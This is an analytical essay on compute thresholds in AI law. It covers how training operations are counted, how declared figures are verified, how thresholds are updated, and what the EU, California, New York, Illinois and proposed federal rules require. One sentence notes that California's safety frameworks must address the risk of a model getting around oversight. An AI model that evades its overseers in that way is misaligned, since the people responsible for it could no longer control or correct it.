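Synthetic data can move the total much further. Suppose a third of the example's training data, 5 × 10^12 tokens, came from another model with 10^12 active parameters, and the developer kept one sample in ten. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating all the samples took 10^26 operations. The Commission counts the discarded samples, which raises the total to about 1.4 × 10^26. Counting only the kept samples would give 4.6 × 10^25.

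The Commission leaves out synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. The developer in the example could therefore bring its total back to 3.6 × 10^25 by publishing the dataset, without changing the model. Erben and colleagues would exclude all synthetic data that could be reused to train other models. Otherwise, they argue, a company that generates its data would have a higher count than one that buys the same data from a supplier. They acknowledge that the AI Act's recital on synthetic data supports counting such data.

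The count for a distilled model depends even more on the accounting rule. Suppose the developer uses the original model as a teacher for a small model with 2 × 10^10 parameters, and both process the same 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, well below the European threshold. Running the teacher over the text takes another 1.2 × 10^25, which brings the total to 1.4 × 10^25, above the threshold. Adding the teacher's own training brings it to 5 × 10^25. Teachers usually process less text than this, so 1.4 × 10^25 is at the high end for a count that includes running the teacher but not training it. The Commission includes the operations that produce non-public synthetic data but leaves out the teacher's training, which suggests that this is the right count under its guidelines.

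Developers also use compute for experiments and abandoned runs. If this came to 7 × 10^25 operations in the example, including it would take the total just above 10^26. The Commission leaves out compute that improves a model only through what researchers learn from it, and Erben and colleagues leave out abandoned runs for a similar reason. Excluding this compute keeps the count tied to one model, but a developer can then use a lot of compute to find more efficient methods and train a very capable model with a low official total.

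Merging models raises the risk of counting the same operations more than once. Suppose the developer makes three copies of the example model, trains each on different data with another 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and averages their parameters. Training each copy has taken 6.1 × 10^25 operations in total, and adding the three totals gives 1.83 × 10^26, which counts the shared pretraining three times. Erben and colleagues would count the shared pretraining once and the later training of each copy separately, for a total of 1.11 × 10^26. Even this may overstate the merged model's ability, because merging usually improves a model less than the extra compute would suggest.

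For a mixture-of-experts model built from existing models, however, they would count only the operations used to train the largest one. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10^25 operations, the total stays at 10^25. They admit that developers could use this rule to hide operations. The Commission includes the compute behind all the parameters that went into the new model, so its total is 10^26.

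### The rules in Europe and California

The European Commission published its guidelines for general-purpose models in July 2025. Its *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the July 2026 amendments left the obligations for these models in place.

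As a general rule, a developer should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The developer estimates the total before the main pretraining run and may use either method, provided that the result is accurate to within 30% in its best judgement. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 in good faith could therefore end up above the threshold, at 1.17 × 10^25. If the first estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep monitoring the total. When it notifies the Commission, it must give the number of operations to two significant figures and explain how it estimated them.

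Compute used after release also counts. The Commission treats everything the same developer does to a model after the start of the main pretraining run as part of that model's lifecycle. A developer that pretrains with 8 × 10^24 operations and then makes two updates of 1.5 × 10^24 each has therefore used a total of 1.1 × 10^25, even if it sells the updated versions under new names.

If another company modifies the model, the European Commission, as a rule of thumb, treats that company as the provider of a new model, and so responsible for it, only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. In the example, that is more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The Commission uses a fraction because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. A company that becomes the provider has to document only its own changes, but it also takes on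 the heavier duties for systemic-risk models if the original model was above the systemic-risk threshold.

If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model in the systemic-risk class. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, so a company that knew this figure could use up to 1.7 × 10^26 to modify the model. A company that didn't know the figure and couldn't estimate it would have a limit about fifty times lower. Original developers can therefore lower the limit for modifiers by keeping their training compute secret.

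As the Commission intends, the one-third rule spares nearly all companies that adapt existing models. But it fits poorly with the evidence on reinforcement learning. R1's post-training used about a quarter as much compute as its pretraining, so a separate company that had done the same post-training on DeepSeek's base model would have stayed below one-third. The guidelines describe the fraction as indicative, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore still hold such a company responsible, with little warning.

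California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The statute sets no minimum size for the modification. Under a literal reading, a company that adds 2 × 10^24 operations to someone else's model of 9.9 × 10^25 has developed a model above the threshold, although it did only 2% of the computation. SB 1047's $10 million minimum for fine-tuning would have avoided this result, whereas the current law's revenue condition exempts small companies only from the heavier duties. The definition also doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation or merging, so the total in the example with purchased or generated data could be above or below 10^26.

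### Counting a model's causal history

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, proposes a much broader count in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025). He counts every computation that could have changed the model's output if it had given a different result. If one of those computations used another AI model's output, he also counts the computation behind that model, and so on back through earlier models. The chain ends where a human has significantly changed the material. When it is unclear whether an earlier computation had any influence, he would assume that it did.

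Under Aguirre's method, the small distilled model's count is the full 5 × 10^25. If the teacher had itself learned from an older model's outputs, the older model's training would count as well. Trials that people judged to be failures and discarded don't count. But if an AI system rather than a person chose which trials to keep, the discarded ones might still belong to the model's causal history.

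| Operations | European Commission | California | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included | Included |
| Generating synthetic data | Included unless the data is public | Not mentioned | Included |
| Training a teacher model | Left out | Not mentioned | Included |
| Failed experiments | Left out | Not mentioned | Left out if people rejected them |
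| Models merged into the final one | Included | Not mentioned | Included |

Aguirre's method has the great advantage of closing the gap left by distillation, but the figure it produces no longer indicates how capable the small model is. A modest translation program distilled from a model trained with 10^26 operations would have all of those operations added to its own count. This may be acceptable for Aguirre's purpose, a ceiling on the largest training runs, where evasion is the main concern, but the method would be a poor way to choose which models to test.

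The figure may also be impossible to calculate. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a training dataset built with the outputs of 17 models, many of them from companies that have never disclosed their training compute. Text from AI models is also common on the public web. Read strictly, Aguirre's rule would require tracing that text to its sources, while the Commission excludes it because nobody can reliably identify it.

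### Checking a declared figure

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to evaluate models and fine their developers since 2 August 2026. A fine for miscounting would require evidence that the declared figure was wrong. The simplest check is to ask the developer for both the hardware-based and the architecture-based estimates and compare them. Erben and colleagues recommend this and would use the geometric mean (the square root of the product) as the official count. They consider the hardware estimate easier to verify and less commercially sensitive, because the other requires details of the architecture and dataset. A regulator could accept averages for the whole cluster, because complete logs from 100,000 chips, where something fails about every half hour, would be unwieldy.

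This comparison is good at finding mistakes but poor at finding fraud. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a developer that used 1.8 × 10^25 operations might declare 9 × 10^24 without looking suspicious. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence of a breach. If the developer invented the inputs to both calculations, even a perfect match is weak evidence that the declared figure is true.

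Cloud providers can supply evidence independent of the developer, in billing records that show how many chips a customer rented, for how long and how the chips were connected. In the worked example, 16,000 chips at full speed for 65 days could have performed 9 × 10^25 operations, two and a half times the true figure. The records therefore give an upper limit, which data on traffic between chips could lower. They help much less when the developer owns its data centres or belongs to the same company as the cloud provider. Erben and colleagues also note that about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission would need cooperation from other governments. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud providers to confirm the figures.

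A register of chips or clusters is better suited to finding runs that nobody declared, although it only shows who could have trained a large model. Its usefulness depends on the size at which registration starts. Executive Order 14110 required reports on clusters above 10^20 operations per second. The cluster in the example has a peak speed of 1.6 × 10^19, but at 40% utilisation it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about six months. Aguirre would start stricter checks at 10^18, equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, and have hardware owners report the total computation their hardware performs. Recording the work on the chips themselves would be even more accurate, but Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the necessary technology did not yet exist.

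As another independent check, a regulator can work back from electricity use to chip-hours and then to operations. If each of the 16,000 chips, with its share of cooling and other equipment, drew 1.4 kilowatts, the run would have used about 35 gigawatt-hours. The result depends on assumptions about the type of chip, its utilisation and the efficiency of the building, so this check can expose a large understatement but can't settle a case close to the threshold. The regulator also can't tell from the electricity meter whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

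Erben and colleagues also suggest comparing a model's test scores with its declared compute and investigating models that score unusually well for that compute. This could provide leads, but distillation and reinforcement learning produce the same pattern even when developers report honestly. Employees may be a better source, since they can know first-hand about a hidden training run or a false figure. The AI Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to them.

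Training spread over many sites makes most of these checks less reliable. Each cloud provider has records of only part of the run, individual clusters may be too small to register, and the power use at any one site may look ordinary. A regulator would have to combine records from several companies, often in several countries, and show that they belong to the same run. The architecture formula, 6 × N × D, still works because it doesn't depend on where the chips are, but the regulator then has to rely on the developer for the number of parameters and tokens.

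## Setting the number and keeping it current

Once a law defines which operations count, it must set a threshold for their total. A higher threshold covers fewer harmless models but also misses more of the dangerous ones. The right balance depends on how burdensome the duty is, and it shifts as training runs grow and algorithms improve.

### The cost of the duty

Let p be the probability that a model trained with a given amount of compute is dangerous, B the harm that the duty would prevent if it is, and c the cost of the duty. Applying the duty is worthwhile if

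p × B > c

If the probability p that a model is dangerous rises with compute, the threshold for a duty should be set where p reaches c / B, where c is the duty's cost per model and B is the harm it prevents when a model is dangerous. Some invented figures show how much that point varies between duties. If notification costs $10,000 and prevents $10 million of harm by prompting officials to follow up, it is worthwhile when at least one model in 1,000 is dangerous. Testing that costs $2 million and prevents $500 million of harm is worthwhile when at least one in 250 is. For an insurance requirement that costs $50 million and prevents $1 billion of harm, the figure is one in 20, so it should start at a much higher threshold. A ban costs whatever the forbidden model would have been worth, and supporters of treaty ceilings justify that cost by including human extinction in B.

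Nobody has measured p or B for AI models, so the formula can't produce a number. It does explain why people who agree on the evidence may still want different thresholds if they have different duties in mind. The regulator's capacity also matters. If an agency that can properly study twenty models a year has to study a hundred, it will study them badly, and B will fall for all of them.

A law can also reduce the harm from misclassifying models without moving the threshold. LawAI, a legal think tank, recommends combining compute thresholds with tiered requirements, carve-outs and exemptions. If a developer can get an exemption by showing that its model is harmless, wrongly covering that model does less harm, so the legislature can justify a lower threshold.

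### Above, at or below the frontier

Executive Order 14110 set its main threshold above the frontier, at 10^26 operations, or about five times GPT-4's training compute. This places no burden on developers at first and gives officials time to prepare. It also exempts every existing model, which makes sense only if the danger starts with larger ones. In this case the preparation time was short, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that two publicly available models had passed the threshold by April 2025.

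Erben and colleagues would set the threshold at the frontier, to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argue that a fixed level of capability gets harder to track with compute as algorithms improve, but that compute remains a fair guide to which models are the most advanced at any one time. New abilities should also appear first in these models, and their developers have the money to test for them. But a model leaves this group when larger ones arrive, even though it is no less dangerous. A model that reaches the same ability a year later with less compute may never enter the group.

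A threshold below the frontier covers many of these followers. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have classed models trained with at least 10^24 operations as "medium-concern". A training run of that size costs about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's rental price. In *RTFB*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought this threshold was too low. Most models at that level are harmless and some of their developers are small, so the reasoning above supports only a light duty there.

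The European Union's threshold of 10^25 shows how quickly a fixed number can fall behind the frontier. It was close to the frontier when legislators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. Kumar and Manning's data then included four models above 10^25, the largest of them Google's Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25. Nobody has amended the threshold since, and it is now well below the frontier. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, is at fifty times the threshold.

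### How many models a fixed threshold will cover

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models above each threshold up to the end of 2028. They start with the total compute available for AI and assume it grows about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold from a detailed forecast of chip supply and 6.3-fold from past growth in training compute. They chose the weights, three to one in favour of the lower estimate, by judgement.

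They then assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to answering users. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of all training compute. They also vary the largest single run's share of the year's training compute between roughly 5% and 50%. They run the calculation 1,000 times with different values. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

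| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| 10^28 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 3 (0–8) |

The median forecast is that more models will pass 10^25 each year, with 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The growth is slower than exponential because the total rises by a smaller percentage each year.

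Kumar and Manning also consider thresholds that depend on the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, a rule covering every new model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute would apply to 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. A threshold of about a third of the largest run would cover 6 to 8 models a year, and one of about 3% would cover 20 to 24. The one-tenth threshold therefore comes close to the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues have in mind, though the forecast for 2028 ranges widely, from 7 to 35 models.

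Kumar and Manning checked their method by using it to reproduce the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% range. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it seems weaker than that because they had already used data from those years to choose the method's assumptions.

Later counts give the forecasts a little more support. Epoch AI counted 24 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024 and about 30 by the middle of April 2025. At that pace the total would have reached about 45 by the end of the year, which is the median forecast. The forecasts for higher thresholds are harder to check. Epoch AI's September 2026 summary listed no model above 10^27, which is within the forecast range of 0 to 5 for the end of 2026. Sam McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26, which suggests that the count at that threshold may be towards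 the lower end of its range, though his statement covers only one company.

The number of models above a threshold also differs from the number that a law covers. Kumar and Manning point out that the AI Act doesn't apply to models available only outside Europe and may not apply to image and video generators. But it can apply to companies that modify a model, and the forecast leaves these out. Their data come from Epoch AI's list of notable models, which omits many smaller ones, so the forecast probably undercounts models at the lower thresholds. One company may release several models in a year, so 165 models could mean far fewer than 165 regulated companies.

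### Why better algorithms argue for a lower threshold

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow, which is a reason to raise it. But there is also a reason to lower it, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI used language models released between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, puts models that took different tests on a single scale of ability. Its estimate of the rate of progress is higher than the earlier one but broadly consistent with it.

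Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes the race to build superintelligence, published a much higher figure in the same month. He looked at "catch-up" progress, meaning how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier one, and estimated that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. He called this a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

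The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure mainly describes improvements in pretraining. Catch-up progress also includes better post-training, and a follower can distil an existing stronger model, which the leading developer can't do. Some of the apparent progress may also come from small models that do well on popular tests without matching the older model's wider abilities. Even so, catch-up progress is more relevant to a threshold meant to control an existing danger, because the regulator wants to know how soon somebody else could produce the same ability below the threshold.

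If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

t = 1 / log₁₀ r

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25 in about 2.1 years. The same drop would take about 1.3 years at a factor of six, and seven to ten months at Scher's rates. A legislature that wanted to keep covering the same capability would have to divide its threshold by ten each time the compute needed fell tenfold.

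Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year. If a threshold of 10^25 exactly matched the largest run when it was set, a regulator who wanted to cover only the largest runs would need to raise it 25-fold two years later, to 2.5 × 10^26. A regulator who wanted to cover a particular capability would instead need to lower it ninefold, to about 10^24, even if the compute needed for that capability fell at the slower rate of threefold a year.

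Whether the threshold should be lower or higher depends on why a capability is dangerous. If a model can help a beginner make a pathogen, it can still do so two years later, when more people can afford to train one like it, which favours a lower threshold. Models that find software flaws are different, because the software's owners can use the same kind of model to repair them. If defenders keep up, existing capabilities become less dangerous and most of the concern moves to models with abilities nobody has prepared for, which favours a higher threshold. A law that uses one number for both dangers can't suit both. Kumar and Manning similarly say that the case for a relative threshold depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's distance from the frontier.

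### Who changes the number

In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold by a delegated act, a rule it makes under a power given to it by the legislature. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can object within three months and can extend this period by another three. This is quick for a legal change and lets specialists make the decision, but it gives companies and governments a reason to keep lobbying the Commission. Erben and colleagues propose adding regular reviews, with advice from expert groups.

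The AI Act gives the Commission somewhat conflicting directions for updating the threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As those models improve, the threshold should rise. But the Act also lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend the threshold, and these favour lowering it. A developer may contest the presumption, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users. These powers make the exact number less important but lead to more case-by-case disputes.

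From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must assess each year whether the law's definitions are still suitable and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power. Elected politicians therefore remain responsible for the number, and a company can't lose its exemption through an official's decision. But the legislature may not act on a recommendation. Even if it acts on one made in January and the amendment takes effect a year later, the compute needed for a given capability may have fallen three- to sixfold by then.

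With automatic indexing, the law contains a formula for updating the threshold, such as dividing it by three every year. No further decision is needed, and developers can plan years ahead. But the formula may be wrong. If efficiency improved sixfold a year and the law assumed threefold, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years. A developer could also gain by delaying a run until an upward adjustment took effect, or by starting early to avoid a downward one. Indexing dollar thresholds to inflation, as in SB 1047, is much easier because a public statistics office measures inflation, while no comparable body measures algorithmic progress.

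A threshold can also adjust itself if it is set relative to the frontier. Kumar and Manning describe a rule under which, at the start of each quarter, the regulator looks up the largest model and applies the duty to every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. The company with the largest training run then effectively sets the threshold for everyone else. With Grok 4 as the largest model, the duty would start at 5 × 10^25 operations. If somebody trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, it would start at 5 × 10^26, and a competitor could release a new model almost as large as Grok 4 without any duty. Secrecy is also a problem, because the regulator can't calculate the threshold without knowing the size of the largest run, and once it publishes the threshold, anyone can work out that size.

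Effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, is meant to keep the threshold at a constant level of capability. If efficiency had tripled every year since a reference year, a run of 10^25 operations two years after it would count as 9 × 10^25. Applying an average adjustment like this has the same effect as automatically indexing the threshold. A more accurate adjustment would measure each developer's own methods, which are trade secrets. It would probably also require comparing a trained model with a reference model, in which case the measure would no longer be available before training.

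OpenAI has proposed a related measure, pretraining perplexity. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, the company published in November 2026 how its perplexity had improved over time, called on others to do the same, and suggested using this to pace frontier development. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Both more compute and better algorithms improve it. As a trigger, it would miss gains from reinforcement learning. Companies would also have to measure it on the same text, and a developer that trained on that text would get a misleadingly low score.

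LawAI recommends choosing a capable body to update the definition and giving it the information and expertise it needs. It also recommends periodic reviews and a clause stating the law's purpose. The purpose clause may be the most useful, because without it an official who sees both larger training runs and better algorithms can't tell whether to raise or lower the threshold.

### The dispute over 10^25 in late 2026

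Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) is a set of proposals mainly for the American federal government. It covers only developers whose models need more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's summary page, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likewise says that the rules "should apply only" to models and companies above these levels.

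CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* cites a Politico report of 16 October that Anthropic had been showing a draft bill to members of Congress. David Sacks objected the next day. In a post on X reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

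On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a letter again asking Congress for regulation, this time in five areas (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Sacks responded the same day. According to EconoTimes, he argued that the rules would impose fixed costs that large laboratories could absorb more easily than small firms and independent developers. The article doesn't mention the size condition.

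That condition answers most of the objection about small firms. A startup that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, earns $50 million and spends $200 million on research would be outside the framework at any compute threshold. Similar conditions are common. California's law has one, and McGuireWoods, a law firm, describes a federal draft from June 2026 whose mandatory duties fall mainly on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's draft bill is less certain to have the same condition. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) attributes the size limits to the framework, on which the bill builds, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals. If Congress removed the limits, Sacks would be right about small developers, since renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations costs only about $7 million.

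Sacks has a better case about successful companies that are well behind the frontier. The framework would cover a business that earns $600 million from selling AI software and trains its own model with 2 × 10^25 operations, even if that model was far weaker than the leading ones. More companies will reach this position as the market grows, because the framework adjusts the revenue limit only for inflation. This fits the word "eventually" in his October post. But testing and outside evaluation are a smaller burden for a company with $600 million in revenue than for the independent developers he spoke of in November.

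The two sides also disagree about what the threshold is for. Sacks compares 10^25 with the largest training runs, which he puts at about 10^27, a hundred times higher. Using Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest run is only fifty times higher, but that still supports him if the law is meant to cover only the frontier. Anthropic's framework starts from the compute needed to train a potentially dangerous model. Anthropic expects that amount to fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

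By Anthropic's standard, 10^25 is less strict than it looks. If efficiency has improved threefold a year since October 2023, a model that would have needed the executive order's 10^26 operations then needs only about 3 × 10^24 now. A threshold of 10^25 in late 2026 therefore exempts models more capable than those the order exempted when it was new. This calculation is rough because it applies an average rate for pretraining to all models, but a faster rate would make the difference larger. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt the software company in the example. If McCandlish is right, it would also exempt most of the Claude models of 2026, unless the law covered every model from any company with one above the threshold.

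A higher threshold might not end the dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that in August Sacks had already argued that testing models before release would "create long queues" and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. He was objecting to the duty itself, so his objection applies to the largest developers too.

The framework and the draft bill also seem to differ on who could correct the number later. The framework calls for a government agency to review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year. But Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who found the power to make rules "almost nonexistent" in the bill. He called it very strong in the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill introduced in the House in the summer. One possible reason for the weaker power, according to Bullock, is that a president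 who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a strong one. But under the weaker power, Congress would probably have to pass an amendment whenever 10^25 became too low for Sacks's purpose or too high for Anthropic's.

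## Safety duties and commitments triggered by a threshold

A law with a compute threshold must also specify what developers have to do when they reach it. Heim and Koessler recommend that crossing the threshold trigger notification and testing, and that the test results then determine the safeguards. The existing laws all use compute to determine which developers they cover, but most let the developer decide which test results call for which safeguards.

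### How the two stages work

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations under a two-stage rule with a threshold of 10^26. It knows in advance that it will cross the threshold, so it notifies the regulator and protects the model's weights against theft during training. Usually during training and again before release, it tests the model for a short list of dangerous abilities, each with a preset capability threshold.

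If the model stays below every capability threshold, the developer may release it with ordinary precautions. If it reaches one, the developer must apply the matching safeguards, perhaps filters that block questions about pathogens and tighter security for the weights. If no available safeguard would reduce the danger enough, the developer must withhold the model or stop training it. The developer must test the model again after a substantial change.

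Capability tests often give no clear answer. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. It had not established that the model had reached the capability threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule that out. Under a rule that required proof of danger, Anthropic could have released the same model with lighter safeguards. A two-stage law therefore has to settle who bears the burden of proof, as well as who designs the tests and who judges whether the safeguards are adequate.

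The government could make most of these decisions. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. That exception prevents a slow agency from blocking every release, but it would also let dangerous models through if the agency were overloaded.

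A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took a similar approach, with an explicit compute threshold. It would have required any developer above the threshold to submit its models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Neither bill has become law.

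### What four laws require

The table covers the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315).

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Notify, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
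| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | All: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Large: publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Safety framework and disclosures, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |
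| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 2027, audits from January 2028 |

The European law comes closest to the two-stage design. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The Act then presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union that stems from the most advanced capabilities. When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. Poor performance in tests would be the natural evidence, so a developer may have to do much of the required testing to get an exemption from it.

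Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including by red-teaming, and assess and mitigate their risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The duty to mitigate goes beyond disclosure, but the Act contains no capability thresholds or list of required safeguards. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, supplies some of the missing detail. Developers that sign it define levels of risk in advance and decide before each release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in another way.

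Besides imposing fines, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the European market. These powers may matter more to a large company than the fine. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's law requires much less of a developer that meets only the compute condition. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, covering matters like the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. The report need not include test results. For example, a company with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations must also report serious incidents, but the law does not require it to evaluate the model for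 dangerous abilities.

If the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million, it must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, involves outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. It must also cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer's transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use.

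New York's law, as amended, has the same trigger as California's but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Illinois also sets a 72-hour deadline, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, according to a fact sheet from Carahsoft, a technology supplier.

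The Illinois audit requirement is new among the state laws. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must retain an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that the auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest. The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

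The law takes effect in 2027, but some of its most important duties start later. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* dates the framework duty, like the audit, to January 2028. The three state laws impose light requirements, but the firm argues that they apply to any developer whose models people can use in those states, which covers practically every major developer in the world.

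### Two earlier American attempts

Executive Order 14110 imposed only the first stage. Developers above its threshold had to tell the federal government about their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their red-team tests. The order did not require them to add safeguards, whatever the tests showed. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made this reporting quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order was not in force long enough to show whether officials would have learned anything useful from the reports.

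The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047), which California's governor vetoed in September 2024, would have gone much further. Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it, write a safety protocol and make sure the model could be shut down promptly. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable mass casualties or comparable harm. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

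This last rule is the biggest difference from SB 53. Under SB 1047, a court could have found that a developer had followed every procedure and still should not have released its model. Critics could reasonably object that developers would not know in advance what counted as unreasonable, since the field had few agreed tests. Supporters could reply that negligence law has always used such standards. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom argued instead that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Yet a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and no rule against unreasonable risk.

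### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It creates three tiers of developers, each with more duties than the one below. Developers enter the lowest tier based on compute and move up based on their size.

| Tier | Trigger | Added duties |
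|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model above 10^26 FLOP | Transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

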